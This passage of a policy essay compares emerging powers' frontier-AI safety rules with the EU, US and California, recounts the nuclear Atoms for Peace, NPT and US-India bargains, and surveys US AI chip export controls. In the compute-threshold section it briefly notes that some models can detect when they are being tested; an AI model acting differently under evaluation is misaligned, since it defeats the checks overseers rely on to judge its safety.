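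In the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the main document on catastrophic AI risk comes from a company. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI group, has published a framework that focuses first on biological threats and cyberattacks and calls for closer scrutiny as a model's abilities pass set levels. GCSP counts this as a UAE framework. There is some basis for this, because G42's chairman is also the national security adviser, but the framework binds only G42, and the company can change it.

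The Emirates' main aim abroad is to become a centre for AI infrastructure, which requires American chips. A safety framework can reassure the US government, which licenses the chips' export.

Company frameworks may also acquire legal force. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that new legislation increasingly treats them as a way to hold companies to account. They graded 12 frameworks against 65 criteria because it was unclear what each one committed the company to do.

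### How the rules compare

The table compares the four emerging powers' AI rules with the EU's AI Act, Trump's June 2026 executive order and SB 53, a 2025 California law.

| Instrument | Does it bind? | Risks named | Compute threshold | Testing before release | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: TC260 framework | No | Loss of control, cyberattacks, cut-off chip supply and others | Not among its three main grading criteria | Advised; binding for services that can sway opinion | Advised |
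| India: guidelines | No | Malicious use, loss of control, national security and others | None | Voluntary | National database proposed |
| Brazil: Senate bill | Not yet | Harm to rights, systemic risk | None | Risk assessment for general-purpose models | Would be required for serious incidents |
| UAE: G42 framework | Only the company, by choice | Biological threats, cyberattacks | None; uses levels of ability | Yes, stricter for more capable models | Company procedure |
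| EU: AI Act | Yes | Systemic risks | 10²⁵ operations | Required | Required |
| United States: executive order | Voluntary for developers | Mainly cyberattacks | Applies to "covered frontier models" | Government access for up to 30 days | Under debate in Congress |
| California: SB 53 | Yes | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control | 10²⁶ operations | Large developers must publish their methods | Required |

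None of the four emerging powers has a binding rule aimed at catastrophic AI risk. The EU does, and it can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Companies can show that they meet the AI Act's duties by following a code of practice. The code is voluntary, as the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* explains, but the duties apply whether or not a company signs it.

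SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must normally report a critical safety incident, such as a dangerous loss of control, within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. No official has to approve a model before its release.

Trump's order is weaker still. It directs federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to models before release, and it rejects compulsory licensing. GCSP calls it a template that other governments could adapt. But developers with something to hide, the ones officials would most want to examine, can decline to take part.

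The Chinese and US governments therefore both describe serious dangers from frontier models but leave most of the precautions to AI companies.

### What a compute threshold measures

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a model falls under stricter rules. Regulators like such thresholds because a developer can estimate a model's training computation before training begins, and because they spare small companies. For an ordinary large language model, a common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data, then multiply by six to get the number of operations.

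Suppose a company trains a model with 1 trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens. Training would take 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³, or about 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations, just above California's threshold. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 30,000 chips would need a little over three months.

The company could stay under the threshold by using 16 trillion tokens. That would bring the total down to 9.6 × 10²⁵, and the model would probably be almost as capable. The total would still be far above the EU's threshold, so the model would face the stricter rules in the EU but not in California.

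More efficient training is a bigger problem. Suppose better methods halve the computation needed for a given level of ability every year. After one year, a company could train a model as capable as the first, and no less dangerous, with about 5.1 × 10²⁵ operations, below California's threshold. After four years it would need only 6.4 × 10²⁴, below the EU's threshold as well.

A regulator could lower the training-compute threshold each year, but it would then catch more and more harmless models. Training compute also doesn't account for later improvements. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) notes that further training and extra computation while a model is running have significantly strengthened recent systems.

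The report, whose contributors are mostly Chinese, defines frontier AI by ability and sets no compute threshold. GCSP, by contrast, says TC260's framework has a special tier near 10²⁶ operations, but its article came out before the framework's September 2026 edition. The main grading principle in that edition instead uses the setting where a system is used, its level of intelligence and the scale of its use.

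The difference could matter in a negotiation. American export controls give Chinese companies a strong reason to train with fewer chips, so a common compute threshold might cover an American model but not an equally capable Chinese one. A threshold based on capability would apply equally to both, but someone would have to test the models, and some models can now detect when they are being tested.

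### The case that the major powers agree

The most ambitious claim about these rules comes from the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, which launched its study in Geneva in July 2026. According to ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026), the study finds that the United States, China, the EU, India, Brazil, South Africa, South Korea and the UAE are adopting complementary approaches to the most severe AI risks. It identifies four:

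- AI that can carry out large cyberattacks or disrupt the control of nuclear weapons
- AI that helps people make biological or chemical weapons
- manipulation of the public on a very large scale
- irreversible loss of human control over highly autonomous systems.

The group proposes a Global Compact that would leave national systems in place but add common minimum safeguards. ICT4Peace reports that the group's president, Sundeep Waslekar, told the launch meeting that countries could agree on a compute threshold of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations, common testing standards and a register of dangerous incidents. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations would face strict rules if the threshold were set at the lower end of that range, but none if it were set at the upper end.

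Some of the evidence for convergence is persuasive. No government wants terrorists to have AI that can design pathogens, and both China's TC260 and California's legislature take loss of control seriously. Most of the governments in the study also favour some kind of testing before release. Regulators in Brussels and Beijing could probably agree on what a test for dangerous biological knowledge should contain, even if they kept the most sensitive results secret.

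But the agreement among the eight jurisdictions is less independent than it seems. The four risks closely match those in the EU's code of practice. METR (2025), an American organisation that evaluates AI models, based a sample company framework mainly on that code, and the framework lists cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and manipulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has the same four headings. A shared vocabulary is useful, but it can spread because lawyers reuse a good draft, without each government reaching the same conclusion independently.

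The evidence GCSP lists for the group's claim also mixes instruments of very different strength, including laws, Indian guidance, a Chinese standards document and a company policy from Abu Dhabi. GCSP and ICT4Peace helped host the launch, so their favourable accounts are not independent.

Rules against AI manipulation can have opposite aims in different countries. The Strategic Foresight Group worries that AI could undermine democratic processes, while China's security minister worries that it could weaken one-party rule. If a model helped citizens organise a peaceful protest, a European regulator might see no problem, but a Chinese regulator might see the very risk that the rules are meant to prevent. Countries' aims are much closer on cyberattacks and biological weapons, so it would be easier to start aligning policy there.

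Governments may also agree that a risk exists but rank it very differently. India puts access first, and TC260 puts development first. The experts Ebner and colleagues surveyed rated military use of AI the most severe danger, but the EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes. The Strategic Foresight Group covers AI in nuclear command but not military AI as a whole.

The World Internet Conference used public information up to August 2026 to assess 24 countries on 22 indicators. Most had suitable institutions, but fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment measures preparation on paper, so even these results may overstate how prepared some countries are. GCSP suggests that companies everywhere should report serious incidents within about 72 hours, as New York's RAISE Act requires, but most of these countries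 have no established system to receive the reports.

National rules of this kind place almost no burden on Western governments, which do not have to share technology or accept foreign inspectors. For the same reason, the rules give emerging powers no new incentive to act differently. India's guidelines and China's framework came from domestic policy, and there is little sign that either government tightened its rules in response to a Western law.

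The Strategic Foresight Group proposes that countries that import AI use their power as customers. Even if they build no frontier models, they could demand safety certificates, insurance or risk assessments before a system enters their market. Brazil and South Africa have large markets, and the UAE invests heavily in AI infrastructure. A developer that wanted Brazilian government contracts, for example, would have a commercial reason to submit to Brazilian tests.

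This would work best against harm that occurs where people use the product. It would do less about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's help. Even if Brazil kept an untested model out of all its hospitals and ministries, someone in another country could still use the model to design a pandemic that reached Brazil.

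## Nuclear technology in exchange for restraint

A trade can give an emerging power an incentive for restraint that parallel national rules lack. Since the 1950s, Western governments have offered civilian nuclear technology to states that promise not to use it for weapons. Recent proposals to offer AI chips in return for restraint are modeled on this trade. The nuclear trade has lasted long enough that we can compare countries that accepted its terms with India, which refused them and later obtained better ones.

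### Atoms for Peace and the CIRUS reactor

The trade began with Eisenhower's *Atoms for Peace Speech* (1953), in which he proposed to the UN General Assembly that governments with nuclear materials contribute some of them to an international atomic energy agency. The agency would guard these materials and distribute them for use in medicine, farming and especially electricity generation in "power-starved areas". Eisenhower expected knowledge of the bomb to spread anyway, "possibly" to every country. If secrecy was going to fail, sharing the technology at least gave Washington some say in how others used it.

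Eisenhower also wanted these contributions to start shrinking the great powers' stockpiles. That part of the plan failed, and the American arsenal grew from under 2,000 warheads in 1953 to more than 30,000 in 1967. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in Vienna in 1957, but it inspected and advised rather than serving as a bank for bomb material. Even inspection developed slowly. Eisenhower had said that one attraction of the plan was that it could start without the "irritations and mutual suspicions" of setting up worldwide inspection.

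India was an early recipient of nuclear technology. In 1955 Canada agreed to build it a 40-megawatt research reactor near Mumbai, later named CIRUS. According to Cirincione's *Oh Canada!* (2006), Canada supplied half of the first uranium fuel. The United States supplied the other half and the heavy water the reactor needed to run. India promised to use the reactor and its products only for peaceful purposes, but IAEA inspectors did not verify that it did.

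A reactor of this type turns some of its uranium into plutonium, roughly one gram for every megawatt of heat sustained for a day. If CIRUS ran at its full power of 40 megawatts for 250 days a year, it would make 40 × 250 grams, or about 10 kg. The IAEA treats 8 kg as enough for one bomb.

In May 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from CIRUS and called it a "peaceful" nuclear explosion. Cirincione calls this cheating and adds that India now admits it was testing a weapon design. Declassified records at the National Security Archive make the breach look less clear-cut. Canada's agreement to supply the reactor contained minimal safeguards, and India had insisted that "any peaceful purposes" included explosions. India's promise of peaceful use was therefore too vague to settle whether the test broke it. Canadian officials had also learned by 1968, six years before the test, that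 India might be working on a device.

Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India. The main exporting countries, including Canada and the United States, formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to apply common export controls. In 1992 the group made "full-scope safeguards" a condition of major sales, requiring buyers to open all their nuclear material to IAEA inspection instead of only the imported part. India refused, which shut it out of most nuclear trade.

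### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

By 1974 most governments had a more precise version of the trade. They opened the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) for signature in 1968, and it took effect in 1970. Four articles contain the bargain, in the text of UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office:

- Article II: states without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them, or any "other nuclear explosive devices".
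- Article III: the same states accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. Every member promises to supply such states with nuclear material and specialised equipment only under safeguards.
- Article IV: all members keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. Those able to help others develop it must do so, with regard for the needs of poorer regions.
- Article VI: every member promises to negotiate "in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament.

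The phrase about other explosive devices closes the loophole that India used. In the 1960s engineers hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear blasts. Article V entitles non-nuclear members to a share of the benefits at low cost, but the nuclear states would have to supply the device.

The non-nuclear states' duties are much more precise than the nuclear states'. Each non-nuclear state must start negotiating a safeguards agreement by a set date and bring it into force within 18 months. The nuclear states must pursue disarmament talks "at an early date", with no deadline, target or inspector. Article IV doesn't specify how much technology anyone must share.

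Article IX of the Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France qualified, and so did China, which first tested in October 1964. India first tested more than seven years after the cutoff, so it can join only by giving up its weapons. Changing the date would require approval from a majority of members, including all five nuclear-weapon states, so China alone could keep India out of the category.

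#### How safeguards work

A state under safeguards declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors then check the declaration with measurements, seals and cameras. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships out 60 kg. It should have 90 kg left. If inspectors find 89 kg, they have to decide whether the missing kilogram is a measurement error or a theft.

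It is difficult to account for all the plutonium at a large plant. If a plant handles 800 kg a year, a 1% measurement error is 8 kg, enough for a bomb. Inspectors therefore also rely on cameras and surprise visits.

Accounting also cannot detect material that a state never declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, an NPT member under safeguards, had run a large secret weapons programme. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement under which a state provides more information and lets inspectors visit more places. Article III does not require the five nuclear states to accept inspections, although each has opened some civilian sites.

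### The charge of nuclear apartheid

India exploded five more nuclear devices on 11 and 13 May 1998. Jaswant Singh's *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998) defended the tests to an American audience in *Foreign Affairs*. Singh was a senior adviser to Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee and soon became foreign minister.

Singh's argument was partly about equality. The five recognised powers said that nuclear weapons kept them safe, and continued to modernise their arsenals while telling other countries to do without them. If deterrence works in the West, Singh asked, "by what reasoning will it not work in India?" India would accept either disarmament or equal security for everyone, but not a permanent division between nuclear haves and have-nots.

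The other part was about India's location. Nuclear powers or their allies covered a belt from Vancouver to Vladivostok, and the American deterrent also protected Japan, South Korea and Australasia. Singh considered only Africa and southern Asia to be outside this arrangement. India had fought a war with China in 1962, two years before China's first nuclear test. Singh also accused China of passing nuclear technology to Pakistan in violation of the NPT.

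Singh dated the turning point to 1995, when the NPT's members extended it indefinitely. The treaty had required them to choose, after 25 years, between an indefinite extension and one for one or more fixed periods. Singh argued that India could have kept its nuclear option in reserve as long as nobody had formally legitimised the five arsenals, but that the extension made them permanent.

Some of India's neighbours and citizens rejected this account. An article in the South Asian magazine Himal argued that India was safer in early 1998 than a decade before, because its relations with China, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka had improved. It also pointed out that India had long called nuclear deterrence "abhorrent". The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* accepts that Indian leaders had come to see the weapons as essential to security, but gives equal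 weight to a strong public desire for international recognition, which technology alone could not have satisfied.

The usual reply to Singh is that more nuclear states mean more danger. The NPT's preamble says so, and according to Graham and Shaw (1998) this belief helped win the treaty's indefinite extension. Graham had led the American effort at the 1995 conference. Arithmetic supports the belief, since five nuclear states form 10 pairs that could go to war with each other, nine form 36, and 30 would form 435. Most pairs have no quarrel, but each new state also adds weapons that someone could steal or launch by mistake.

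People worry most about India and Pakistan. Pakistan carried out its own nuclear tests on 28 and 30 May 1998. In May 2025 India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear-related roles, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), as reported in Asia Bulletin's *With approx 190 warheads, India widens nuke arsenal lead over Pakistan* (2026). SIPRI called the crisis unusually severe but noted that both governments took steps to avoid escalation. A supporter of deterrence could cite that restraint as evidence for Singh's position.

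The danger of nuclear weapons is a good reason to keep the number of nuclear states low, but it doesn't explain why those states should be these five, and it is also an argument against their own arsenals. But if every state without a nuclear protector acted on Singh's principle, the world would have dozens of nuclear powers, and India would be less secure.

### Four outcomes

Between 1991 and 2008 several emerging powers settled their relationship with the treaty, on very different terms.

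| | What it promised | Who inspects | What it kept | What it received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China (1992) | Not to help others get the bomb; to negotiate on disarmament | IAEA, at civilian sites China offers | Its nuclear arsenal | Recognised status; later, American reactor technology |
| South Africa (1991) | To have no nuclear weapons | IAEA, everywhere | Weapon-grade uranium, under safeguards | An end to nuclear isolation |
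| Brazil and Argentina (1991) | To make no nuclear explosives, even peaceful ones | Each other, and the IAEA | Uranium enrichment plants | Assurance about the neighbour; easier nuclear trade |
| India (2008) | To separate civilian from military plants and control exports | IAEA, at civilian plants only | Its nuclear arsenal | Foreign fuel and reactors |

China had denounced the NPT as discriminatory for two decades, much as India did. It could join without giving up its weapons because it had tested before the cut-off date. Joining changed its duties as an exporter, but Singh's complaints about Pakistan suggest that accession alone did not change Chinese behaviour enough. A more specific deal had a clearer effect. In 1997 China promised to start no new nuclear projects in Iran, and in 1998 Washington activated a dormant agreement that let American companies sell China reactor technology.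 Singh saw this as American indulgence of a proliferator.

South Africa built six nuclear bombs with uranium it had enriched itself. President F. W. de Klerk ordered their destruction in 1990, took the country into the NPT in 1991 and revealed the programme only in 1993. IAEA inspectors then used the enrichment plant's operating records to check that no material was missing. De Klerk's government gave up the bombs mainly because Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Cold War was ending and it wanted to end South Africa's isolation. Western technology was at most a secondary inducement. In the 1970s the United States had stopped supplying fuel for a South African research reactor, and South Africa had responded by making its own. Isolation may have made the bombs harder to keep, but it had not stopped South Africa from building them.

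Brazil and Argentina had no nuclear weapons, but in the 1980s each had a uranium enrichment programme outside full safeguards and some reason to wonder about the other's. Elected governments replaced military ones in both countries, and their presidents began visiting each other's secret plants. In 1991 they created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), under which each country's inspectors check the other's sites. A further agreement brought in the IAEA. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

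This resembles the assurance game, in which each side is willing to hold back if it trusts the other to do the same. Inspection raised that trust, and the two governments achieved this with little Western payment. Their task was easier than India and Pakistan's because they had not fought each other for more than a century. Brazil still guards its technology. In 2004 it used screens to hide parts of its centrifuges from IAEA inspectors and protect trade secrets, until the two sides agreed on a compromise. Brazil has not accepted the Additional Protocol.

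### India's exemption

The United States imposed sanctions on India after the 1998 tests, as American law required. Strobe Talbott, the deputy secretary of state, then held a long series of talks with Jaswant Singh. In an account from Brookings (2016), Talbott says the talks involved both conciliation and contest. By late 2001 Washington had lifted most of the sanctions, although India had signed neither the NPT nor the test-ban treaty.

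President George W. Bush and India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, announced a nuclear deal in July 2005. It depended on an exemption from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose 45 members decided by consensus. More than 150 experts and organisations urged the group to refuse, in a letter reported in the Arms Control Association's *Experts and Organizations from 24 Countries Call on Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2008). Governments proposed more than 50 amendments to the American draft at a meeting in August 2008. The opposition gave way under further American pressure, and the final text contained only about a dozen superficial changes, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2008). The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Public Statement* (2008) records that its members, including Argentina, Brazil and China, adopted the exemption by consensus on 6 September.

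#### What India gave

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *INFCIRC/734 (Corrected)* (2008) lists India's side of the bargain. India would separate its civilian nuclear plants from its military ones, place the civilian plants under IAEA safeguards and sign an Additional Protocol for them. It would align its export controls with the group's and withhold enrichment and reprocessing technology, which can produce bomb material, from states that lacked it. It would also continue its own moratorium on nuclear tests and support negotiations on a treaty to end the production of bomb material.

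India had already offered some of this with nothing in return in 1998, when Jaswant Singh announced the same moratorium and willingness to negotiate on bomb material. The inspections and the formal export rules were the larger gains. But India decided which plants were civilian, and it kept eight of the 22 power reactors it had built or was building outside inspection. It did agree to close the CIRUS reactor, which shut down in 2010 after fifty years.

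#### What India received

Suppliers could now sell India fuel, reactors and dual-use equipment for its inspected civilian plants without requiring full-scope safeguards, although they kept stricter limits on enrichment and reprocessing technology. Manmohan Singh called the decision the end of India's "decades-long isolation from the nuclear mainstream", as Disarmament Diplomacy reported. Congress approved the US-India agreement within a month, by 298 votes to 117 in the House of Representatives and 86 to 13 in the Senate.

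If India tests again, the exemption requires members to consult each other and then follow the group's ordinary procedure, but it doesn't say that trade will stop. The Carnegie Endowment points out that the exemption contains none of the strict conditions in the Hyde Act, which Congress had passed in 2006 to limit the damage to non-proliferation. Other suppliers could therefore sell to India on looser terms than American companies could.

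South Asian Voices' *The U.S.-India Nuclear Deal Ten Years On* describes the deal as an admission that nuclear sanctions were needlessly harming relations with a country that could help balance China. Restraint was never Washington's main purpose, and American negotiators set out few specific expectations. By 2018 the two countries were holding more joint exercises and India was buying more American arms, but India still resisted American policy on Iran and on buying Russian weapons.

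### Were the critics right?

Cirincione made the most precise prediction, that India's output would rise from between 6 and 10 weapons a year to as many as 30. India had too little uranium to supply all its reactors and its weapons programme. Suppose it mined 400 tonnes a year and its power reactors used 350, leaving 50 for weapons. If imports replaced 250 tonnes of the reactors' supply, India would have 300 tonnes of its own uranium for weapons, even if all the foreign fuel stayed in the inspected plants.

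India has not built warheads that fast. SIPRI estimated its arsenal at about 190 warheads in early 2026, and estimates from 2008 put it at 60 to 70. That is an average increase of about seven a year, within Cirincione's range for India without the deal. Even if India had built all 190 after the exemption, the average would be about 11 a year. Uranium was evidently not the only limit. A weapons programme also needs reactors and reprocessing plants to turn uranium into plutonium, and a government that wants more warheads. India may also have stored plutonium that it has not yet used in weapons, which a count of warheads would miss.

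Pakistan's response is harder to judge. Estimates of its arsenal rose from about 60 warheads in 2008 to about 170 in 2025, so both countries have nearly tripled their forces in a slow arms race. But Pakistan was already building a second plutonium reactor before Bush and Manmohan Singh announced their deal, and it might have expanded its arsenal without the deal. Seven years after the announcement, a column in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn concluded that the supposed grave threat to Pakistan had "fizzled".

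The damage to diplomacy was more visible. Pakistan asked for a similar deal, but talks with the Obama administration fell apart, according to an article in South Asian Voices. Since 2009 Pakistan has also blocked negotiations in Geneva on ending the production of bomb material, because a ban would lock in India's larger stock. India has therefore given up nothing by promising to support that treaty. China has kept building reactors in Pakistan and claims that contracts from before it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004 allow it.

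The NPT survived the deal, although some opponents had warned that it would unravel. North Korea had announced its withdrawal in 2003, before the deal, and no other member had left by the 2026 review conference. But the deal did subtler harm, because non-nuclear members such as Japan and Brazil had accepted inspection of all their nuclear activities in order to buy reactors, and India could now buy them while keeping its bombs. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argued that this undermined the non-proliferation regime, while supporters said the deal had brought India into it. When India applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2016, China insisted that members must belong to the NPT, and the group did not admit India.

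The supporters' economic predictions were less accurate than the critics' warnings. American companies expected billions of dollars in reactor sales, but ten years later they had very little work in India, partly because Indian law exposed suppliers to claims after an accident. Russia was the only foreign partner with a working plant there. Nuclear power supplied just over 3.5% of India's energy in 2017, barely more than in 2002.

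### The 2026 review conference

Members of the NPT review it about every five years. The eleventh review conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, as the previous two had in 2015 and 2022.

The immediate dispute was over Iran. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran refused, and also objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear facilities. Many governments wanted the conference to express concern about the IAEA board's finding that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw that he had no consensus and never put the text forward.

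Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that the conferences should stop concentrating on regional disputes. Wan (2026), in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference*, thinks the focus on Iran hides the shortcomings of the draft itself. The drafting history supports Wan. The five nuclear states disagreed about almost everything else, but they worked together to remove commitments to disarm. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the last version no longer contained:

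- references to the urgency of disarmament
- a call for a successor to New START
- criticism of larger and more modern arsenals
- the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely.

That last principle would have addressed Jaswant Singh's complaint about 1995. The draft instead called for "constructive dialogue" that might help future arms control. Even with an agreement on Iran, therefore, the document would have been weaker than earlier promises.

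The nuclear states have not ignored Article VI throughout the treaty's history. The world had about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s and has some 12,200 now. But most of the cuts came from agreements between Washington and Moscow, and SIPRI attributes the remaining decline entirely to the dismantling of retired warheads. With New START gone, there are no agreed limits on the two largest arsenals for the first time since 1972, as Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, points out. China's arsenal is growing quickly, and at the conference its delegate dismissed an American proposal for multilateral talks as an attempt to shift responsibility away from the country with the largest arsenal. (Russia's is in fact slightly larger by most counts.)

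Brazil and South Africa, which kept their side of the bargain, were among six countries that complained afterwards about the nuclear states' inflexibility. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned those states not to assume that others would keep their non-proliferation promises if the nuclear states did not keep theirs.

So far, most other states have refrained from building nuclear weapons. *Risky Business*, from the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, credits the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and the arrangements around it with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states. The treaty does not deserve all the credit, because South Africa, Brazil and Argentina had strong reasons of their own for restraint, but it gave them a recognised way to prove that restraint. The European Leadership Network's *The NPT after New York* (2026) stresses that most members remain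 committed and that a final document is a poor measure of a conference. In *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, Elbahtimy (2026) calls such arguments "self-soothing", because a treaty also depends on its members' continued political support. Elbahtimy reports that by the final day even many of the NPT's traditional supporters hardly cared whether the draft passed.

Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) recommends more talks among the five on transparency and crisis communication. It notes that Washington and Moscow cooperated to reach consensus at the 1985 review even though their arsenals were near their peak. Kimball goes further, proposing that all five freeze their long-range missile launchers and bombers at current numbers, with verification. That would give non-nuclear states something they could measure, but it would also keep China well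 behind the United States and Russia, the kind of unequal rule Beijing once denounced in the treaty.

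## AI chips as a bargaining tool

Advanced AI chips now give Western governments some of the bargaining power that reactors and uranium fuel gave them in the nuclear trade. Developers need tens of thousands of chips to train the most capable models, and the United States and its partners dominate the supply chain for the best chips. The US government can therefore grant or refuse access to chips that China, India, Brazil and the Gulf states all want. So far it has mainly used this power to deny chips to China, and it has rarely asked for precautions against catastrophe in return for access.

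### Who makes the chips, and what a licence does

The American company Nvidia designs the chips that most AI developers prefer, but TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. TSMC depends on machines that print tiny circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes those. Japan, South Korea, Germany and Britain supply other tools and materials. According to *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), the United States and its democratic allies account for more than 90% of the supply chain's total value.

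Washington therefore needs other governments' help, and it has offered concessions to get some of it. When it tightened its export controls in December 2024, it offered exemptions to countries such as Japan and the Netherlands that adopted matching rules, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

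A licence rule can allow sales as well as block them. Suppose a Brazilian cloud company orders 1,000 chips that need a licence. The seller must tell the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) who will own the chips and what they are for. BIS can refuse the sale, approve it, or approve it on conditions, such as guards at the data centre or a ban on renting the chips to certain customers. BIS normally rejects applications under a "presumption of denial", but an application under case-by-case review has a real chance of approval. The rules also cover chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, because US law applies to foreign products made with American technology.

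### From the 2022 controls to the 2026 rule

In October 2022 the Biden administration stopped Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to China. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* calls the policy a landmark in US-China relations. Chinese companies soon found ways around it. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* explains that developers could make up for weaker chips by using more of them, and that the rules relied too heavily on limiting how fast chips exchange data, which manufacturers could easily adjust. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made in China, although the controls were supposed to hold Chinese factories at 14 or 16 nanometres, an older and less efficient generation.

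In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a rule on AI chip exports worldwide. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the rule divided countries into three groups: close allies, which faced almost no restrictions; countries under an arms embargo, including China and Russia, which could not buy the chips; and a large group in between. Each country in the middle group, which included India, Brazil and the Gulf states, could import the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2027. It could double that limit by signing an agreement with Washington on technology security.

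This was the closest the United States came to a general offer of chips in return for good behaviour. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarised its aim as giving the best chips and models to buyers who accepted "certain safety and security mitigations". But most of the required measures protected chips and models from theft or resale, and did little to make the models themselves safer. The groups also caused resentment. Turkel, writing for the Hudson Institute, reports complaints from Latvia, Estonia and Lithuania, which are NATO members but were not in the top group.

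The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. That left some confusion about which older restrictions still applied. Quartz (2026) reported that Chinese AI companies may have used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to buy Nvidia's newer and faster Blackwell chips without a licence. A year after the announcement, BIS (2026) issued guidance that companies with headquarters or a parent in China had needed a licence all along, wherever they operated.

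Meanwhile Trump loosened the rules on direct sales to China. In December 2025 he said Nvidia could sell China the H200, a strong chip from the generation before Blackwell, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. The law firm Baker McKenzie lists the conditions BIS attached in January 2026. American customers had to have enough chips, an independent American laboratory had to test the exports, and sellers had to check who would use the chips, including anyone using them remotely. The conditions did not require Chinese buyers to test their models for dangerous abilities.

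According to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*, Nvidia had reportedly shipped no H200s to China under the new policy by the time of the May 2026 summit, because Beijing had restricted purchases. Offering chips gives Washington little leverage if the Chinese government prefers that its companies buy Chinese ones.

The United States and China have traded export controls before, but the US did so for access to minerals. In November 2025 it suspended for a year a rule that extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. In exchange, the law firm Squire Patton Boggs explains, China suspended new worldwide controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. China can therefore use its rare earth supply as a bargaining tool too.

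#### The rule on data centres

Chinese companies could still rent computing power abroad, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls the "path of least resistance" around the controls. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* notes that it was unclear whether BIS had legal authority over renting, and supports a bill that would settle the question.

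The rule in force since 19 November 2026 deals with the problem by controlling the chips rather than the rental. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a seller anywhere in the world needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence.

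The rule sets the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 such chips. At the speed assumed in the earlier compute-threshold example, 760 chips would need more than ten years to train a model that 30,000 could train in about three months. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips for ordinary work, but not for training a frontier model. It cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work among several connected data centres, because the rule counts those together.

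BIS (2026) announced the rule as a way to stop companies from circumventing existing restrictions, and did not mention catastrophic risk. The rule also requires licences to send the best chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because BIS thinks someone might divert them to China. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the seller reports the sale. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Brazil more easily than a Brazilian company can.

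The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) criticises the rule for not explaining why Brazil is on the list, and suggests that the reason may be the data centre that Chinese-founded TikTok has planned at the port of Pecém. Whatever the reason, Washington imposed a new restriction on Brazil without offering terms for lifting it.

#### Congress

Lawmakers from both parties want stricter controls. The House put three chip bills into its final version of the annual defence policy bill, and The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on 9 December that Congress was on track to pass them within days. The year before, Nvidia had successfully lobbied, with White House support, to have a similar measure removed.

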